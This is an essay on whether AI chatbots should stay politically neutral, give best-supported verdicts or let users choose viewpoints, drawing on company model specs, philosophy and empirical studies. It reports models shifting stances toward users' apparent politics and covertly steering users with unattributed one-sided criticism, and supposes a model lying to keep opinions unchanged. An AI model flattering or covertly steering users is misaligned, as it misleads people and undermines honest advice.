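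OpenAI also forbids the model to pursue its own agenda, including by emphasising facts selectively, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial topics. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it may say that it has no opinions, or call the topic complex and summarise both sides. If the user insists that it pick a side, it may say that it is flipping an imaginary coin. It should give each view space in proportion to the view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards conflict when many people believe something that the evidence contradicts, and the passage doesn't specify which takes priority.

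OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a replacement for that version on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the two texts "philosophically and practically similar". He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in hard cases. That would be a serious weakness in rules about politics, where hard cases cause most of the problems.

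The current version of OpenAI's guidelines keeps objectivity as a strong default, according to 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report. Users and business customers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like. OpenAI had explained in March that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. Timoneda found that GPT-5.5 moved its position on abortion towards each user's apparent politics, which is a fault under this rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new rules.

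Anthropic relies more on describing a character. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage from the constitution saying that Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build biological weapons, the constitution mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values. Anthropic also lists behaviours it wants: Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to pass the "ideological Turing test", which means describing each side's position in a way that side would recognise and support.

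Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on traits written in the first person. Under one, Claude should answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Under another, it isn't Claude's place to offer an opinion on subjects such as abortion or gun control. The traits can conflict with the desired behaviours. Claude is not supposed to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", yet it should give the best case for most viewpoints on request, and a good case can change someone's mind. Whether Claude can do both depends largely on the meaning of "unduly", which Anthropic doesn't define there.

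One of Claude's intended traits is respect for traditional values and institutions. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* took this as a sign that Anthropic was aligning Claude with current political demands in the United States. The evidence for this is weak. The full description of the trait includes traditional values "alongside more progressive viewpoints", and Anthropic says it was already training models on traits of this kind in early 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. Still, Anthropic chose which values to name, and people whose values are neither traditional nor progressive might wonder why theirs were left out.

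Anthropic also uses Claude's system prompt to reinforce even-handedness, while conceding that this doesn't always work. In the prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic told the model that it need not deny having political opinions but could decline to share them. OpenAI's sample answer on affirmative action was "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic's wording is more candid. Researchers have repeatedly found that models lean towards some answers, whether or not they have opinions in the human sense, and a user told that a model has no opinions may wrongly conclude that it has no leaning.

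Google has tended to be more cautious. In safety rules quoted by Kempt and colleagues, it told raters of LaMDA, one of its earlier chatbots, to mark down "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement". In 2024, Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about elections and sent users to its search engine instead. Its guidelines for the Gemini app otherwise call for several points of view on political topics, unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left, and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. Meta also suggested a system prompt for Llama 4 that instructed the model not to refuse political requests.

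All four companies let business customers depart from the default. Anthropic says customers who use Claude through its programming interface rather than its apps can configure the model to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. Google's customers can write their own system prompts, and anyone who downloads a Llama model can retrain it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it replies "No". OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction.

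OpenAI has made a stricter promise for ChatGPT itself, saying it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. The promise covers deliberate instructions from OpenAI, so it wouldn't rule out a slant the model picked up in training.

### Why complete neutrality is impossible

Some critics object that these companies are promising something no model can do. The argument goes like this:

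1. An answer of readable length can include only some of the true and relevant things about abortion.
2. Choosing among them requires a standard of what matters most.
3. People who disagree about abortion often disagree about that standard too. One person would begin with the moral status of the fetus, and another with what happens to women who cannot get an abortion.
4. A general rule, such as equal space for each side, only moves the disagreement. Someone still has to decide what counts as a side, and whether popularity or evidence should earn a view more space.
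5. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because it withholds information that would have helped some people, and some arguments, more than others.

If all five steps are right, no answer is neutral by the standards of everyone in the dispute. Stray points out that accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem either, because a selection of true statements can still mislead. Jillian Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), arguing that people understand neutrality differently and that the training data, the algorithms and the way people use a model all introduce bias.

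Defining neutrality as having no effect on anyone's opinion would be a mistake, as Stray explains. A developer using this definition could measure users' voting intentions before and after conversations, then train the model until the average change was zero. But people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, and the training would penalise both. If a user came across a strong new argument about abortion, the model might hide evidence for it, argue against it or even lie to keep the user's opinion where it was.

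Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, which, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they say can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to do so. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting several reasonable views or telling the user that the answer is slanted. Others apply to a whole model or to the market, where people could choose among models with different leanings.

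The reply works for many ordinary cases. Suppose one answer describes opponents of legal abortion as people who want to control women, and another says they believe a fetus has a right to life. The second isn't perfectly neutral, but most people on both sides could agree that it describes those opponents' beliefs more fairly. The impossibility argument shows that no answer satisfies every standard, but some answers can still be less slanted than others, and a developer can remove an unfair description without first finding a perfect one.

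Approximation is less helpful when the standards conflict. In much of Europe, the law allows abortion on request early in pregnancy and restricts it later, so a European reader might expect an answer to treat that as a main position. An American campaigner who thinks abortion is always wrong, or never the state's business, might say that including this position blurs the real disagreement. Neither including it nor leaving it out is simply more neutral. Stray proposes asking people on each side whether an answer represents them fairly. A developer would then prefer the answer that all sides approve of equally and as highly as possible, but would still have to decide whose approval to seek.

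### Public reason, and whether it applies to companies

Philosophers had argued about neutrality long before chatbots, mostly in connection with governments. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls observed that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, yet must live under the same laws, which the state enforces in their collective name. He concluded that officials should justify their decisions on fundamental political questions with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept, an idea he called public reason. A judge could appeal to equality or public health, for instance, but not to the authority of the Bible.

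Public reason offers less support for reticent chatbots than it may seem to. It restricts the kinds of reasons officials give, but they still have to reach a decision. In a footnote, Rawls applied it to abortion and wrote that any reasonable balance of the relevant political values would give women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months. He later explained that he meant the footnote as an opinion, not an argument. Still, a model that followed public reason could give a view on abortion law, as long as it supported the view with reasons of the right kind.

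Rawls also distinguished a state's aims from its effects. A state can avoid trying to favour one religion, but it can't ensure that its laws leave every religion equally popular. The distinction applies to language models too. A developer can reasonably promise not to try to move users towards one side of the abortion debate, but not that an accurate answer will persuade equal numbers of people in each direction.

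Raz opposed the whole approach. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that governments may promote worthwhile ways of life, partly because personal autonomy is valuable only when people have good options to choose from. In *Facing Diversity* (1990), he criticised Rawls for trying to recommend a theory of justice without claiming that it was true. Raz thought that anyone who recommends a theory as the right one for a society is already claiming that it is sound.

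The same criticism applies to a developer that presents reticence as staying out of the argument. OpenAI says an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". But the idea that each person should reach their own conclusion about abortion is itself a moral position. Some religious believers think their church's teaching should settle the question, and that private judgement is a poor guide. A developer can still defend reticence, but it has to argue that independent judgement is worth protecting rather than pretend it has no values of its own.

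It is also doubtful that a company has the duties of a state. Rawls did not apply public reason to newspapers, churches, universities or other private associations, which may argue from whatever convictions they have. OpenAI can't tax or imprison anyone, and people who dislike ChatGPT can use Claude or Grok. A Catholic publisher does nothing wrong by selling Catholic books, and it is hard to see why a small company shouldn't offer a Catholic chatbot.

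The best case for treating some developers differently rests on their power. OpenAI itself expects AI to become a foundation for society, comparable to basic internet infrastructure. If people need a service for work, school and dealings with public offices, they can't easily avoid its political slant, especially when only a few companies make the strongest models. Because this power is influence rather than coercion, it supports a weaker duty than a state's. The duty also varies with the developer's influence, so a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users has a strong reason not to take sides by default, while a campaign group's chatbot has very little.

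Respect for users' independence would also justify letting business customers set an assistant's viewpoint, provided that users know. People who open a campaign group's assistant expect it to argue the group's case, but those who ask a shopping or homework assistant about affirmative action don't expect its answer to depend on a hidden instruction. OpenAI's rules against some forms of deception may cover the worst cases, but developers that base their case on users' independence should require a visible label, which would deal with the problem directly.

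### The charge that reticence protects the status quo

Some critics say that a model that won't take sides helps whoever is already winning. Existing law stays in force unless someone changes it, so people who want change need to persuade others, while people who don't can often wait. OpenAI agrees with the critics about refusals, saying that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China's government censors discussion of the killings, so a chatbot that changed the subject would help the censors.

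When a model surveys the arguments instead of refusing to answer, someone may hear a good case for changing the law for the first time, which helps reformers. Withholding an opinion on abortion also doesn't consistently help one party, because the existing law suits one side where abortion is legal and the other where it is banned. At most, reticence would favor whichever side had already won in a particular place.

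The charge is more serious for moral views that later generations came to see as obviously wrong. Under OpenAI's current rules, models should condemn slavery, but in 1850 many educated Americans defended it. A chatbot following the same rules then would probably have treated slavery as a contested question and presented both sides. OpenAI admits that its principle may leave a model neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. If models can take a side only once nearly everyone agrees, they can't help bring about that agreement.

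A model that gave opinions would not necessarily have been better. A company in 1850 might have trained its chatbot on contemporary newspapers and sermons, hired raters who shared the common prejudices, and produced a model that defended slavery very persuasively. A reticent model would at least have shown slaveholders the abolitionists' best arguments. People who want models to take sides tend to assume that the models will share their moral insight, but the companies that train the models may not share it.

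But the reticent model would have done that only if it counted the abolitionists as a side worth including. Stray suggests that an answer should represent significant positions, meaning those that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people. OpenAI's 2025 rules gave views space based partly on how widely people accept them. Both rules keep out much nonsense, but a rule based on popularity also gives little room to small movements with good arguments, such as the early abolitionists. A developer can reduce this effect without having the model give an opinion, by telling it to include a minority position when the argument for it is strong. The developer then has to judge which arguments are strong.

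## The view that models should give the best-supported answer

Supporters of a second view think that if developers have to judge arguments anyway, the model should share that judgement with the user. By default, it should give the position that the evidence and arguments best support, along with the strength of that support and the main objections. When neither side has the better case, its answer should make that clear. Supporters who think the arguments about abortion are evenly matched can therefore want the model to give no verdict on it.

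### What users lose when a model won't judge

In *When to teach for belief*, John Tillson (2017) imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker who learns that he has lung cancer asks his doctor why nobody warned him, and the doctor replies, "You never asked." Tillson concludes that people who know something have a duty to pass it on when being wrong about it could do serious harm. That duty is harder to deny when someone has asked, as a chatbot user has.

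Listing arguments without assessing them may teach the user little. A summary of the death penalty debate, for example, will probably include the claim that executions deter murder. In 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether they do. A user who doesn't learn this may give the claim too much weight.

A survey can also create false balance, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or argument strongly favours one. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, and classed just over half as giving roughly equal attention to human causes and natural fluctuations. Stating the true balance of expert opinion may not correct the impression. The psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists took each side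 of various questions, and also showed some of them a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling near-consensus from real disagreement. A chatbot that writes "most scientists accept this" and then gives each side a paragraph of equal length might have the same effect.

A model that states no view of its own may still favour one side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models in *Advising or Convincing?*, on subjects from public policy to software design. They first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, a user then raised the same question, mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking it through. The models' replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the side the model had chosen, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way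 as the model. In 85% of the critical replies, the model presented no view as its own.

These results are a better argument for disclosing a model's leanings than for having it give opinions. The open model Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions when it had to choose, but never stated a view when advising on them. Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong position on only 4%, so withholding its views hid very little. A developer worried about hidden influence could have its model disclose which way it leans, or could train it to lean less.

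### When to aim at truth and when at compromise

Whether a model should judge a dispute depends partly on the kind of dispute. The philosopher Pamela Robinson describes one easy case in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023). Alice and Bob want to see a film but disagree about whether the cinema is open. An AI system deciding for them should use an epistemic solution, which aims at the truth and treats each person's opinion as evidence. If the system already knows that the cinema is closed, it has no reason to send them there just because Alice believes it is open.

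Carla and Dan agree on the facts, but she wants to ski and he wants to snorkel. Neither holiday is the correct one, so the system should look for a fair compromise. On an earlier conference poster, Robinson called this a political solution.

Moral disagreements are harder to classify. Emma thinks that she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't have to. Both would enjoy the holiday, and both would give it up if they thought taking it was wrong, so their disagreement isn't about taste. Robinson assumes one of them is right. If there are no moral truths, she says, compromise may be the only sensible solution.

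One epistemic method is to weigh how likely each moral view is against how bad it would be to ignore it if it were true. Suppose the probability that Emma is right is $p$. If she is, keeping the money is a wrong of size 10. If she isn't, giving it away is a needless loss of size 1. (Robinson's example has no sizes; these are invented.) The expected cost of keeping the money is $10p$ and that of giving it away is $1-p$, so the system should recommend giving whenever

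$$10p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

Fred could lose even with a view that is very probably right. On abortion, the result would depend largely on the size assigned to each harm, and the two sides would never agree on those sizes. Someone who regards abortion as killing a child would enter an enormous number for the harm of allowing it, and someone who thinks a ban forces women through pregnancy would do the same for the harm of a ban.

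Robinson doesn't think either kind of solution is always right for moral disagreements. She recommends whichever design carries the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and what would be lost as a result. That risk depends heavily on the quality of the information. A system that guessed people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and then found a compromise might be riskier than one that weighed the arguments of moral philosophers, but better information about people's views could make the compromise less risky. She also warns that people who disagree about morality often disagree about what counts as moral evidence, which makes aiming at the truth risky too.

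Her main examples are systems that have to make a decision, such as a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash. A chatbot asked about abortion law doesn't have to decide anything, because it can describe the disagreement and leave the decision to voters. Reticence is a bigger problem when the user has to decide, for example when they have until the end of the week to choose whether to report a colleague's dangerous mistake.

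### Which questions teachers should leave open

Philosophers of education have a similar argument about teachers. A directive teacher tries to persuade students that a particular view is true, while a non-directive teacher helps them understand the competing views without steering them towards one. Michael Hand defends what he calls the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if contrary answers to it are both reasonable.

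Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a study guide to a 2007 paper by Hand, describes two alternatives that Hand rejects. The behavioural criterion counts a question as open whenever people disagree about it. Hand thinks this is too broad, because some people believe the Earth is flat, and that doesn't make its shape an open question. The political criterion counts a moral question as open when the state's commitment to basic rights and liberties doesn't settle it. Hand replies that limits on what a state may force people to do don't limit what schools may teach. For example, a school can teach that vegetables are healthy even though a government shouldn't make anyone eat them.

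In the 2007 paper, Hand asked whether schools should treat the morality of homosexuality as an open question. He examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Many people at the time disagreed that they were acceptable, but on his criterion this disagreement didn't make the question open.

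Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a criterion based on actual politics, under which schools should teach a political issue as open when it is being debated in places such as courts, legislatures and election campaigns. Hess told the education magazine Kappan that this doesn't apply to empirical questions with clear answers. Whether humans cause climate change is settled, and teaching it as open would be wrong, but what to do about it is an open policy question.

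AI researchers also use disagreement to find open questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes a set of "no-consensus" questions, defined as having more than one valid answer and being likely to divide people. Where data on human answers existed, the researchers picked the questions that split people most. A split is a sign that a question may be open, but it doesn't prove that both answers are valid.

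Some critics of Hand's criterion share his respect for evidence. Hand argued that teachers who stay neutral on a well-supported claim teach students that agreement matters more than evidence. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith replied that a maths teacher who withholds an answer doesn't lead anyone to think there isn't one. Hand also argued that teachers must use non-rational means to persuade students of something that others may reasonably deny. Tillson replies that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. He still defends a narrower version of the criterion for questions on which a mistake would do serious harm, and he uses agreement among experts to decide what teachers may present as known.

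Tillson's point about evidence matters for chatbots because many contested questions are neither settled nor evenly balanced. Warnick and Smith suggest soft-directive teaching, in which a teacher says which position seems most reasonable, gives the reasons and asks students to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson worries that a teacher who used this tone for everything would make the existence of dinosaurs sound as doubtful as the cause of their extinction. A model could avoid this by stating as fact that dinosaurs existed and presenting its account of their extinction as the leading explanation.

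Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. In a 2018 book, Hand treats rules against killing, stealing and lying as settled, and the morality of eating meat, smacking children and buying expensive private schooling as open. He justifies the settled rules by arguing that people need them to cooperate and avoid conflict. Clayton and Stevens, in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, point out that many leading moral philosophers, including Rawls and Raz, reject this kind of theory. If disagreement among careful thinkers makes a question open, then Hand's own justification is open too. Clayton and Stevens think he really believes that such disagreement isn't enough, but in that case somebody must judge which careful thinkers are mistaken. Hand defended his criterion again in *Revisited* (2025). A company that adopted it would have to make the same kind of judgement about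 its users' beliefs.

### Climate change, abortion and slavery

The table applies three of these criteria to the causes of climate change, abortion and slavery. Slavery appears twice because the date makes a difference.

| Question | Open if people disagree | Open if politically live (Hess and McAvoy) | Open if contrary views are reasonable (Hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans causing climate change? | Open | Settled, as a question of fact | Settled |
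| Should abortion be legal? | Open | Open in the United States | Probably open |
| Is slavery wrong? (asked today) | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Is slavery wrong? (asked in the United States in 1850) | Open | Open | Settled |

A model that treated every public disagreement as open would create false balance on climate change. Hess avoids this only by judging factual questions on the evidence, as Hand does, and reserving the political test for policy questions.

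Abortion is open in every column for an American user, but for different reasons. In a country where no serious party or court case challenges the abortion law, the question would be settled under the political test, even though the arguments would be the same as in Texas. A teacher can look at the politics of the one country they work in, but ChatGPT has users in most countries, so a developer using the political test would need to decide whose politics counted or give different answers in different places.

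Hand's criterion treats abortion as an open question only if both sides have a reasonable case, and some philosophers on each side deny that the other does. People could therefore use the criterion to have a model defend legal abortion or oppose it, depending on whether they think the arguments for fetal rights clearly fail or clearly succeed.

Hand's criterion has its biggest advantage on the question of slavery. The arguments for slavery were already bad in 1850, so a model that applied the criterion correctly would have condemned slavery while Congress was still debating it. But a company that shared the prejudices of the time would probably have misapplied the criterion.

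### Whether developers have the moral authority to judge

Many people accept that a company can train a model on medical evidence but doubt that the company should judge moral arguments. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that a laboratory can test a sample when two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, but no test can show which of two moral philosophers is the expert when they disagree about abortion. Schuster and Kilov conclude that people who reasonably disagree with an AI system's controversial moral judgements have no good reason to defer to it.

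Delphi, an early attempt to automate moral judgement, illustrates the problem. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. A user typed in an action, and it returned a short verdict such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong", based on patterns in a large collection of ordinary people's moral judgements. It gave more plausible answers than other language models of the time, but small changes in wording could lead to wrong ones. Delphi judged torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but torturing one "if others don't see it" was "okay". It judged genocide "wrong", but "okay" if it created jobs. Its creators did not present it as an authority, and current chatbots rarely make mistakes this crude.

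Schuster and Kilov's deeper worry, which would remain even if Delphi had worked well, is that on controversial questions a model that learned from the crowd might have learned a shared prejudice. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that crowds can be wiser than their members. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. People are probably more likely to be right than wrong on most easy moral questions, but nobody can check whether that is true of a controversial one.

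A later study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

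The raters were members of the public, and some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed both problems by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release and by including academics and clergy among the raters. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce the effect of style. Without knowing the source, people preferred the model's advice in 57% of comparisons. The experts preferred it in 55.5%, but there were so few of them that this could easily be due to chance.

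Both experiments measured what readers thought of the advice, and people can prefer advice that is wrong. Style may explain part of the preference, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply to an earlier experiment with GPT-4. The results weaken the claim that a model can't give useful advice about a moral problem, but they don't show that OpenAI is entitled to tell people what to think about abortion.

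Supporters of this view can reply that a model doesn't need authority if it gives its reasons, because users can assess an argument whoever makes it. Some moral beliefs also merit confidence without a laboratory test. People can be more confident that slavery is wrong than they can be of many results in medicine. Reticence requires moral judgements too. These replies are most convincing when the argument on one side is very strong. When it is only slightly stronger, the developer's biases could easily account for the difference, and the model should be much less willing to endorse a side.

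### Whether people should take moral views from a model

Even if a model's moral judgements were reliable, some philosophers would object to people deferring to them. Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so, even though it seems sensible to rely on a doctor about a drug's side effects.

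In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines a woman called Eleanor who likes meat but hears from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong, and believes this without thinking further. Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding. That includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in a slightly different case, such as eating an animal that died naturally. Hills thinks people have strong reasons to seek this understanding, partly because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.

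Sarah McGrath argues instead that the problem lies in choosing whom to trust. People can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but they have no independent way to check the record of someone who claims moral expertise. On Hills's account, deference would be second best even if Eleanor had chosen perfectly.

David Enoch disagrees with both in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that if someone knows a friend judges the justice of wars better than they do, but insists on their own judgement, they accept a higher risk of supporting an unjust war, which would harm other people. Paulina Sliwa (2012) adds that people ask for moral advice all the time, and that someone who wants to do right and acts on good advice can deserve credit for it.

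Enoch's argument is convincing when the stakes are high and the adviser is known to have better judgement. McGrath's point shows why the second condition is hard for a chatbot to meet. Someone who has watched a friend make decisions for 20 years has some evidence about that friend's judgement. A user who has read a few fluent answers has much less evidence about a chatbot's judgement, which may change with a new version of the model.

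Hills's objection applies more to a bare verdict like Delphi's than to an answer that comes with reasons. Moral arguments are also easier for most people to follow than the evidence on climate change, which takes years of training to assess. If a model gives its reasons and the best reply to them, a user can reach the conclusion by understanding the argument. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars would go further and have AI advisers ask questions that encourage reflection instead of giving verdicts. But a user may read only the conclusion, and experiments have found that chatbots' moral advice can change people's judgements. Developers can reduce this problem by putting the reasons first, but they can't make users think about them.

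### One mistake, millions of users

Human advisers make different mistakes from one another. Suppose a thousand people each ask a different friend whether to report a colleague, and each friend has an independent 10% chance of giving bad advice. About a hundred people will get bad advice, and some will find out by comparing the advice they got with others. If all thousand instead ask one model that gives everyone the same answer and has a 10% chance of being wrong, either everyone gets bad advice or no one does. The average harm is the same, but the worst case is far worse, and comparing answers makes the bad advice look better supported.

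Some models answer the same question more consistently than others. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports an experiment in which researchers asked two older OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. GPT-4o's errors would be less uniform, but only because it gave opposite answers to the same dilemma, which is hardly a reason to trust it. The gap between the two models also suggests that changing models can change the advice everyone gets.

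Competition between developers could help if their models made different mistakes, though it would do little for someone who uses only one chatbot. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 28 models. Most were uncertain about ambiguous dilemmas, but several of the largest commercial models shared clear preferences. Later models disagreed sharply on at least some subjects. *MillStone* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the same answer about sanctuary cities, which limit cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, every time, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave that answer 2.2% of the time. This is one of the widest gaps among the issues tested, so it doesn't show how often the models disagree.

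Supporters of the second view can answer that reticent models make uniform mistakes too. A model that leaves the same good argument out of every survey misleads as many people as one that gives them all the same wrong answer, and a model that never warns about a dangerous false belief fails everyone who holds it. Once somebody finds a mistake in a widely used model, the developer can correct it for everyone, but nobody can correct a thousand friends at once. This works well for factual mistakes, but moral mistakes are harder to find because a society may share them. The risk of uniform error is therefore a good reason for developers to be more cautious about moral verdicts than about factual ones.

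### xAI's version

Among the large developers, xAI comes closest to adopting this view as a slogan. Elon Musk announced plans for "a maximum truth-seeking AI" in April 2023, and xAI, the company he founded that year, says that Grok's aim is to seek the truth. xAI must still decide what counts as good evidence and which moral questions have true answers. The company has changed Grok's instructions more than once after complaints about its answers.

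Grok gives more verdicts than its competitors. Pradhan and colleagues found that on public policy, Grok 4.6 reached a verdict in nearly every reply and argued for its chosen side more forcefully than any of the other five models did. Across all subjects, 40% of its replies to a user who wanted help thinking a question through were one-sidedly critical of the user's position, and it presented a view as its own in only about 1% of those critical replies. That impersonal tone suits a reply about whether vaccines cause autism, but in a reply about cancelling student debt, it presents a judgement about fairness as if it were a finding.

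A model that aims at the truth should also give the same assessment to everyone who asks the same question. Grok 4.3 didn't in Timoneda's experiment, where it accommodated only conservatives. The evidence about abortion doesn't change with the politics of the person asking, so at least some of its answers there were not the best-supported ones, whichever side is right.

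## The view that users should choose the viewpoint they hear

A model can treat two people alike while giving them different answers, as when one asks for the socialist case on immigration, the other asks for the conservative case, and each gets what they asked for. Supporters of a third view therefore want users to decide which viewpoint an answer takes. They think developers owe people the controls to do this, a clear label on any partisan answer, and a choice between openly different models.

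### Why adults might want a partisan answer

Adults already choose partisan sources. They subscribe to left-wing magazines, listen to conservative podcasts and ask priests about abortion, and few people think anyone should stop them. Someone with settled convictions may also want help applying them. A Catholic who accepts the Church's teaching on abortion might want to know what it implies about an ectopic pregnancy, and a survey of the abortion debate wouldn't help much. Other people want to hear a good argument for a view they oppose.

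User choice would also reduce the worry that a few employees could push millions of people in one direction, because no single slant would reach everyone.

A newspaper's readers usually know its politics before they buy it, and its critics can read what its subscribers read. A chatbot's answers are private and their politics may be less obvious, so they need labels, but this difference is only a weak argument against letting people choose the viewpoint they hear.

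A bigger difficulty is that many people never open the settings. They would still get a default answer, which the developer would have to choose. The third view alone can't determine that default, so the developer would have to take it from one of the other views, such as reticence or giving the best-supported answer.

Models already answer political questions very differently. The Washington Post tested several, including Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab. OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. But OpenAI doesn't present ChatGPT as a left-leaning product, so its users haven't knowingly chosen that slant.

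### OpenAI's promise of user control

OpenAI describes its aim as keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the instruction to take an objective point of view as a user-level rule in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, meaning that users could override it. The same list includes a rule they couldn't override, against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. A user could therefore ask for a socialist analysis of a housing bill, but a campaign wasn't supposed to get help manipulating particular groups of voters.

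OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes settings that let people adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions. A teacher might want sources, for example, and a caregiver might want empathy. OpenAI says these controls "don't change the facts" and ChatGPT shouldn't simply echo the user's view.

Keeping the facts fixed is easy when the setting changes only the tone, but a political viewpoint also affects which facts an answer includes and which come first. On immigration, a restrictionist answer might begin with pressure on housing and a libertarian one with employers who can't find workers, and both could be accurate. OpenAI's rule would forbid made-up statistics in either answer, but it doesn't determine how much either may omit.

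The Model Spec of October 2026 has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This can conflict with OpenAI's instruction that its models not adopt a political viewpoint by guessing what the user would like. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that someone volunteers for an anti-abortion charity. It could sensibly use that memory when the person asks for help with the charity's accounts, but using it to decide how to answer "should abortion be legal?" would be the kind of guess OpenAI forbids.

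### A menu of viewpoints

In the essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Stanford political economist Andy Hall considers what a model should do when someone asks it what to think. A user asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. The model summarises the arguments, and the user then asks what they personally should think.

Hall describes three possible responses. The model could infer from the user's history that they care about transgender inclusion and quietly give them the best case against restrictions. It could offer a choice between, for example, an analysis from an LGBTQ+ rights perspective and one from a socially conservative perspective. Or it could refuse to give anything but a neutral answer, which Hall thinks is unlikely to last because users dislike refusals.

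Hall prefers giving users a menu of viewpoints to having the model quietly choose one for them. A user whose model chooses quietly may never hear that several European countries have adopted more restrictive guidelines. Knowing this would better prepare the user to talk to people who disagree, even if it didn't change the user's mind. Hall also doubts that a model can tell what someone wants from a political question, since the person asking may be undecided, angry or just testing the model. In research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Hall found that Democrats liked left-wing answers more and Republicans liked right-wing answers more, but both groups liked neutral answers best. People may therefore enjoy agreement in the moment but prefer neutrality on reflection.

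To try out the idea, Hall built a small web app on Google's Gemini. It first gives a neutral answer, using instructions adapted from the system prompts of several companies, and then offers answers from labelled political perspectives. Hall also sketched three ways to build such a menu into a chatbot:

- The model could end a neutral answer with an invitation to read a partisan one. This is the least intrusive design, but few people might accept the invitation.
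- It could show two partisan answers side by side. Users would be sure to see some disagreement, but they would have more to read, and someone would have to pick the two sides.
- Users could choose a perspective before they start. This is the most explicit choice, but most conversations aren't about politics, and people might forget what they had chosen.

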